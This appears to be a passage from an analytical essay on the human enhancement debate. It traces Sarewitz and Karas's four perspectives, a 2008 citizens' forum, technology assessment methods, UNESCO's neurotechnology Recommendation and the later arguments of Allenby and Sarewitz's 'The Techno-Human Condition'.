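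The different words reflect a real disagreement. Laissez-faire advocates want buyers to know what the memory pill does, but that doesn't require a vote on whether anyone may sell it. Essentialists want public education about the risks of enhancement, which is closer to a campaign than to neutral information. Sarewitz and Karas concede that each group expects discussion to favour its own goals. Laissez-faire advocates think better information will help the market advance the technologies, and essentialists think it will turn people against them. They can't both be right, and the losing side might stop supporting the discussion.

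Sarewitz and Karas overlook some agreement among the policies they list. The laissez-faire clearinghouse would publish consumer complaints, and the skeptics want better reporting of side effects after a drug goes on sale. A public register of side effects would serve both purposes. Optimists could also use it to monitor the pill, and essentialists to warn people about it. All four groups could therefore support a register, though it wouldn't settle whether healthy people should be allowed to take the pill.

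Two years after the workshop, David Guston helped run an experiment that tested how informed discussion affects people's opinions. Over a month, 74 people at six American sites discussed human enhancement (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston 2008, *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*). They read a 61-page background document, met for two weekends, and questioned experts during nine two-hour online sessions. They answered the same questions before and after the forum.

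| Participants' view | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that benefits would exceed risks | 82% | 66% |
| Society should avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development | 39% | 53% |
| Government should guarantee access if enhancements cost too much for the average American | 57% | 63% |
| Individuals, not insurers, should pay | 14% | 32% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
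| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |

These results don't clearly favour any of the four groups. Essentialists would welcome the increased concern for natural development, and laissez-faire advocates would like the increased support for individual payment. But most participants still wanted the government to guarantee access, and nearly all remained hopeful. Participants at all six sites asked for more public information, which supports the agreement that Sarewitz and Karas found.

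Another question allowed people to say they had no opinion about the risks and benefits. After discussion, the share who did so fell from 55% to 3%. The share who thought the benefits were greater rose from 23% to 46%, and the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 6% to 28%. Most of the undecided formed an opinion but did not all agree, which suggests that discussion may not produce a moral consensus.

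The experiment is limited evidence about the American public. The participants were volunteers, and only 14% were conservative, compared with 36% of the country, so the views of cultural conservatives were probably underrepresented. The background document may also have influenced the results. One of its fictional scenes described a brain chip that left people unable to sleep without a magnetic device around their heads. Participants might have worried less if they had read about a mild memory pill instead.

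The forum's recommendations also had no formal link to policymakers' decisions, according to *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a book chapter about it. Hamlett and colleagues found that participants felt more competent to discuss such issues afterward but less confident that their opinions could affect politics.

### Goals and technology assessment

Sarewitz and Karas think the four groups talk past one another because they care about different things. Laissez-faire advocates want to protect personal autonomy and efficient markets, optimists want to maximise technological progress, skeptics want better social policies, and essentialists want to preserve a core set of values. Sarewitz and Karas would start by clarifying what enhancement is for. They would ask what scientists are trying to achieve, who is paying them and why, how fast the research is moving,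 and which scenarios are technically plausible.

Stating a clear goal would help with the memory pill. If the goal were to keep older people in work, the public could ask whether the pill does that better than retraining. If it were to help students win places at university, some students would gain at the expense of others. But the proposal suits some groups better than others. Laissez-faire advocates don't think society needs to agree on a goal, because each buyer can have a different one. Essentialists would find their objection confirmed by a clear statement that the goal is to improve on human nature.

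To connect public discussion with research, Sarewitz and Karas suggest two methods that start before a technology is finished. One is constructive technology assessment, developed particularly in the Netherlands and Denmark. Schot and Rip explain in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* that it shifts attention from predicting a technology's effects to involving more people in its design. For example, the developers of the memory pill might ask older workers and teachers what the trials should measure, and learn that users cared more about sleep than about an extra point on a memory test.

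The other is real-time technology assessment, which Guston and Sarewitz had proposed in 2002. Sarewitz was therefore recommending his own method, and the report offers no evidence that it had improved any technology. Sarewitz and Karas say only that researchers were testing such approaches on nanotechnology, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and at Arizona State's new Center for Nanotechnology in Society, which Guston directed. In its fourth-year report, the centre listed two national opinion polls, a poll of leading scientists and the citizens' forum among its achievements. These show that researchers can consult the public early, but not that doing so leads to better products.

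In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It took effect on 12 November, according to Smedley (2025), writing for the agency's UK commission. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies.

According to a January 2026 guide from UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions, under the Recommendation governments should ensure that their laws on enhancement don't worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity, which covers concerns of both skeptics and essentialists. They should also encourage medical innovation, as optimists would want, and keep any use at work strictly voluntary. The Recommendation also opposes using neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy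 children. The guide defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the nervous system, and doesn't mention drugs, so the Recommendation would probably cover a headband that improved memory but not a pill with the same effect.

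## What returned in "The Techno-Human Condition"

In 2011, five years after the workshop, Sarewitz and Braden Allenby published *The Techno-Human Condition*, a book about how people and their technologies change one another. Several of the workshop's ideas reappear in it. Sarewitz and Karas had mostly described the competing camps, but Allenby and Sarewitz argue that the main ones are wrong.

### From the workshop to the book

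Sarewitz gave a lecture at Arizona State on 21 April 2008, after the report and before the book, and a Spanish journal printed it in 2011. In the lecture, *Can Technology Make You Better?*, Sarewitz (2011) begins by congratulating his listeners on owning a "new and improved model human brain and body", meaning that vaccines, schooling and modern culture have already enhanced them. The book opens with the same joke, which Publishers Weekly quotes in its review, *The Techno-Human Condition*.

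*The Techno-Human Condition* reuses other lines from the lecture with small changes. In the lecture, Sarewitz suggests that American troops in Iraq are the most enhanced people in the world. In the book, according to a review in Times Higher Education, the troops are in Afghanistan. Žáčková's Czech review of the book quotes a sentence from page 21 about making humanness an object of deliberate design. The sentence is nearly the same as one in the lecture.

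The connection to the 2006 report is looser and is inferred from shared people and ideas. Allenby helped start the workshop and took part in it, and Sarewitz co-wrote the report. But the lecture's footnotes do not cite the report, and there is no clear evidence that the book does.

The book also grew out of a project on transhumanism, religion and science, according to Arizona State University's *Book explores human-technology co-evolution* (2011). The Metanexus Institute supported the project, with further money from CSPO and the university's centre for applied ethics. Žáčková reports that Allenby and Sarewitz first meant to study transhumanism's effects on the environment.

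### Better abilities and better people

In the lecture, Sarewitz asks whether enhancing individuals would produce the better human beings its advocates promise. He leaves aside whether the technologies will work and whether it is right to use them. He admits that the case for letting adults choose is clearer than most of the objections, since a right is easier to state and defend than "dignity". But having the right to take a drug does not mean that the drug will make anyone's life better.

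Sarewitz's main example is a drug like Ritalin that improves concentration. A jerk who takes it before an exam becomes a jerk with better concentration, and Sarewitz sees no sense in which he is a better person. This is a fair reply to anyone who promises that enhancement will make better people, but it matters less to a student who only wants a higher mark.

Sarewitz and Karas had used traffic to show that many individual gains can add up to a collective loss. In the lecture Sarewitz compares enhancement to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. He adds that people could end up unhappier, because they enhance themselves expecting to do well and then find that their rivals are enhanced too.

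The effect depends on how many people take the drug. Global Issues' *Concerns Loom over Implications of Enhancement Technology* (2011) reports that at a forum in September 2011, Allenby and Sarewitz described a class of 24 children, three of whom take medicines that raise their test scores, and then imagined half the class taking them. Allenby said that 25 percent would begin "to skew the curve". In an online debate that month, Slate's *It's Impossible To Predict Whether a Technology Will Be a "Good" or "Bad" Thing* (2011), he put the turning point higher, saying that he would still be competitive if 25 percent were enhanced but would be "the new subnormal" if 75 percent were. The percentages are only illustrations, but the tiptoe comparison leaves out the point behind them, that each child who starts taking the drug puts more pressure on the parents who had refused it.

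Sarewitz uses the soldiers in Iraq to argue that enhancement does not guarantee a good life. They had smart weapons, night-vision goggles, special diets and probably modafinil, yet he doubts that anyone in his audience would trade places with them. The comparison is unfair, because the war made their lives dangerous and the equipment made them safer. Sarewitz wants them to have every enhancement that might bring them home. The example better supports his other point, that armies and employers may decide what enhancement is for, whatever the individual would have chosen.

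### Intelligence and politics

Sarewitz's most ambitious claim is that humanity's worst problems persist because people want incompatible things and nobody can foresee the long-term results of interfering with a complex system, not because of a shortage of intelligence.

Sarewitz recalls a planning meeting at the National Science Foundation in spring 2001, with participants from companies, government agencies and weapons laboratories, including Sandia. They discussed linking brains directly so that people would understand each other perfectly and live in peace. Sarewitz asks what would happen if an Israeli and a Palestinian negotiator could read each other's minds. He thinks the vagueness of language may be what keeps them talking. When he raised such objections at the meeting, one participant admitted that he "hadn't thought about values".

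But political disputes are rarely only about values. Two parents who disagree about a vaccine may both want healthy children, and better reasoning could help if one of them is wrong about the risks.

Sarewitz illustrates the limits of prediction with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that two Nobel prize-winning economists helped to found. They failed to anticipate the downturns in the East Asian and Russian economies, and the fund collapsed in 1998 after losing $4 billion. The example shows that brilliant people can be badly wrong, particularly when they trust their own models, but not that less brilliant investors would have done better. Sarewitz also picks only failures, although he mentions earlier in the lecture that the world eradicated smallpox.

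Sarewitz criticises James Hughes, a transhumanist who had attended the 2006 workshop, most harshly. Hughes argued that more intelligent citizens would understand politics better, see their own interests more clearly and organise more effectively, which would strengthen democracy. Sarewitz calls this "nonsense" because very intelligent people have led authoritarian movements, and citizens who see their interests clearly may pursue them at other people's expense. But Hughes could be right about the average citizen even if some very intelligent people lead authoritarian movements. Sarewitz also says nobody can know which distribution of intelligence is best for a democracy, which undermines his own confidence as well as Hughes's.

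Two months before the lecture, Nick Bostrom had made a broader case for the social benefits of cognition in *Smart Policy*, an IEET article that he also published in a version written with Rebecca Roache. He cites the link between IQ and income, which is open to the tiptoe objection, but also research that associates higher cognitive ability with better health and fewer social and economic misfortunes. Health is a better example than income because one person's good health doesn't make anyone else ill, though the association doesn't prove that intelligence is the cause.

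Bostrom also points out that governments already protect cognition. They limit lead in tap water, add folic acid to cereals and make children go to school, and none has a policy meant to make people less intelligent. Sarewitz accepts that a nation of chimps would do worse than a nation of geniuses, but he thinks the geniuses might do no better than the present mixture of people. He needs to explain why more intelligence would do no good if less would do harm. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed this kind of challenge in 2006 and called it the "reversal test".

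Sarewitz could answer that people developed their institutions alongside the abilities they have now. But institutions can adapt again, so this supports slow change better than it supports the view that more intelligence would not help.

### Three levels of technology

In the book, Allenby and Sarewitz build these arguments into a general scheme. They summarised it in a New Scientist article, *We've made a world we cannot control* (Allenby and Sarewitz, 2011), shortly after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan. The article describes a nuclear reactor at each of the scheme's three levels. The table adds a concentration drug, which is not one of the article's examples.

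| Level | Nuclear reactor | Concentration drug |
|---|---|---|
| I: a tool that does a job | It produces a steady supply of electricity | It helps a student pay attention for an afternoon |
| II: part of a social and technical system | It feeds a grid that factories, transport and communications depend on | Doctors prescribe it, students share it, and universities and employers raise their standards |
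| III: part of a planet-wide system that nobody can fully understand | Its future depends on moving tectonic plates, fear of climate change and the demand for higher living standards | It might change what people regard as normal attention, how schools teach and how countries compete |

Allenby and Sarewitz think people are good at Level I reasoning, in which an action has a known effect. Vaccines are a Level I success. In Christianity Today's *Humanity+?* (2013), Christina Bieber Lake quotes them as calling it "a category mistake" to assume that a technology that works at Level I will also solve a social problem. For example, a trial could show that a drug improves attention for an afternoon, but not that a country would be better educated if all its students took it.

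*The Techno-Human Condition* goes further and says that cause-and-effect reasoning can do more harm than good at Level III. Fukushima is an awkward example for this claim because more Level I reasoning would have helped there. Tsunamis are a known danger on that coast, and a higher sea wall or better-protected backup generators might have prevented the meltdowns.

The levels are also hard to tell apart. Lake's account of *The Techno-Human Condition* puts the spread of diseases such as SARS by air travel at Level II, but Harle's review puts the spread of disease by aircraft at Level III. Lake notes that Allenby and Sarewitz admit the boundaries are unclear. That is a problem if people are supposed to reason differently at Level III, because they first have to know that they are there. The scheme is more useful as a reminder to look beyond a product's immediate effects.

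Harle, who admired the book, objects that Allenby and Sarewitz attack Enlightenment reasoning while using it themselves. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because people can use a way of reasoning to show its limits, as a meteorologist does when using physics to explain why nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead.

### Ideas that carried over

Four ideas from the 2006 report return in the later work.

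| Idea | Sarewitz and Karas | Lecture, book and article |
|---|---|---|
| Individual gains may not help society | Many separate enhancements will not automatically improve society | Enhancement by individuals "does not aggregate well" |
| Cleverer people may not be wiser | The skeptics doubt that higher IQs would make a better society | A nation of geniuses might do no better than today's population |
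| Institutions matter more than devices | The skeptics would reduce the number of people without health insurance first | The difficulty lies in political and social institutions, and enhancing individual minds cannot remove it |
| A good process matters more than prediction | Society should work out how to reflect and act, without aiming at a particular future | People should imagine many futures, hear more points of view and keep learning |

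The report attributes the doubts about cleverness and the preference for institutions to the managed skeptics, one of its four groups. In the lecture, Sarewitz asserts both himself. The emphasis on process would suit the managed optimists just as well, so the later work does not simply restate the skeptics' position.

It is also vaguer about what to do. In New Scientist, Allenby and Sarewitz propose nothing as definite as the skeptics' assessment office. They recommend learning from farmers who hedge against uncertain weather and from aircraft carriers, whose crews learn continually. But farmers find out within a season whether their plan worked, and carrier crews find out even sooner, while a society that changed its children's genes would wait decades for the results.

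The Times Higher Education reviewer complains of "rather banal take-home lessons", most of which amount to respect for human ignorance. The reviewer also compares the authors' worries about complexity with the economist Friedrich Hayek's arguments against policymaking, and says that they never declare whether they want a transhuman future. The complaint about the lessons is fair where legislators are concerned, because advice to be humble gives them little help in deciding whether healthy adults may buy a memory pill.

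The same reviewer calls anticipatory governance "basically market research", meant to make the public receptive to enhancement before it arrives. This criticism is aimed at the authors' colleagues at Arizona State, whom the reviewer finds missing from the book's bibliography. It applies more directly to the 2006 report than to the book, because the report recommends anticipatory governance by name. But the citizens' forum that David Guston helped run in 2008 is evidence against the charge, because its participants ended up more worried about enhancement.

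### Whether anything new is happening

In 2006 Sarewitz and Karas called the questions urgent and wrote that enhancement might transform society "by transforming human cognition itself". Two years later Sarewitz doubted that anything unprecedented was happening. Enthusiasts say that new technologies will change people from the inside and that genetic changes will pass to their children. Sarewitz replies that the bicycle, an external technology, also changes the brain, since nobody forgets how to ride one, and that such a technology can also last for generations, since he and his great-grandfather both rode bicycles. He adds that Edward Jenner was already altering immune systems in 1796.

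The bicycle example shows that lasting effects are not new. Inherited genes could still raise a new problem, because a child cannot refuse them the way they can refuse to ride a bicycle.

By 2011 the doubt had weakened. The publisher's description of *The Techno-Human Condition* says the difference now is that people transform themselves "from the inside out". In the lecture, Sarewitz had used the same phrase when describing other people's claim. Allenby and Sarewitz may not have written the description, but in New Scientist they too predict that converging technologies will transform humanity and the Earth in unpredictable ways. They seem to have settled on the view that enhancement is very old and that its combined effects are now much larger.

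### From four perspectives to two

At the September 2011 forum, Allenby and Sarewitz said two arguments dominate the debate, a conservative one for state regulation of enhancement and a libertarian one for leaving it to individuals. In New Scientist, they called the quarrel between people who expect salvation from technology and people who fear for human dignity "simple-minded".

Lake, who is sympathetic to the book, thinks this is unfair to the critics of enhancement. She says Allenby and Sarewitz write as if everyone who urges caution believes in a human nature that technology must not touch. In 2006, Sarewitz and Karas had separated the essentialists, who hold that belief, from the managed skeptics. If Lake is right, the book is less careful on this point than the report.

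The Humanist's review, *The Techno-Human Condition*, defends transhumanists. According to the reviewer, they already accept that enhancement will have unforeseen consequences and are already having the discussions that Allenby and Sarewitz call for. Hughes's presence at the 2006 workshop supports this. The reviewer is less reliable about the book's sources, and criticises Allenby and Sarewitz for citing David Noebel, the founder of a Christian ministry, on the religious roots of technology. Sarewitz cites David Noble in the lecture, so the reviewer probably confused the two.

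The clearest trace of the workshop in the later work is a set of labels in slides that Allenby prepared for a conference in May 2015. *An Adaptive Ethic of Human Enhancement* (Allenby, 2015) lists the workshop's four perspectives as laissez-faire, techno-optimism, techno-pessimism and cultural conservatism. The last three are the workshop's original names, which the report had dropped.

Another slide, headed "Main Approaches Fail", deals only with libertarians and conservatives. Allenby says libertarians ignore the effects of one person's enhancement on everyone else, and wrongly assume that anything that benefits an individual is good. His counterexample is a Hitler who needed only two hours of sleep a night. Conservatives, he says, underestimate how popular enhancement is and need the state to impose their beliefs on everyone else, which he calls "profoundly anti-democratic". But a majority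 could vote for restrictions, and many people would call that democratic. The slides give no separate reason why techno-optimism or techno-pessimism fails.

Allenby would replace these approaches with a process that adapts as technologies and values change. He rejects judging actions by their results, because nobody can predict the results, and fixed rules, because cultures disagree about them. He also rejects relativism, since he thinks some ways of behaving are clearly better than others. He does not explain in the slides how people would recognise the better ones without looking at results or rules.

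Allenby's classification of enhancements is more practical. He separates temporary enhancements, such as drugs, from permanent ones and from those that children inherit. The report's table ranked technologies by invasiveness. Allenby's categories are a better guide to how much a mistake would matter, because a user can stop taking a pill.

### Whether anyone can steer it

In the Slate debate, Allenby had given his fullest answer to people who want firm policies. The other two participants were Kyle Munkittrick of the IEET, who favoured enhancement, and Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposed its radical forms. Allenby argued that imagined futures are useful for practice but are no basis for policy now. Gottlieb Daimler could not have foreseen climate change from his new engine in 1885. Allenby also warned against "temporal imperialism", in which one generation forces its morals on later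 ones. He asked what would have happened if an early opponent of medicine had stopped it on religious grounds.

He did not fully follow his own advice. He then said that a country that gives up an enhancement may only weaken itself, because other countries will carry on. That is also a guess about the future, and he used it to question restraint in the present.

Agar worried that Allenby thought it was already too late to stop enhancement, and Allenby answered "yes and no". He doubted that anyone controls where such technologies go, and said the European Union had tried and failed to stop genetically modified crops. At the forum that same month, Sarewitz used Europe's broad rejection of genetically modified food to show that people sometimes refuse a technology. Both can be right, because Europeans could turn down the food without stopping farmers elsewhere from growing it. A country could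 likewise keep a concentration drug out of its schools, but its graduates might still have to compete with foreigners who took it.
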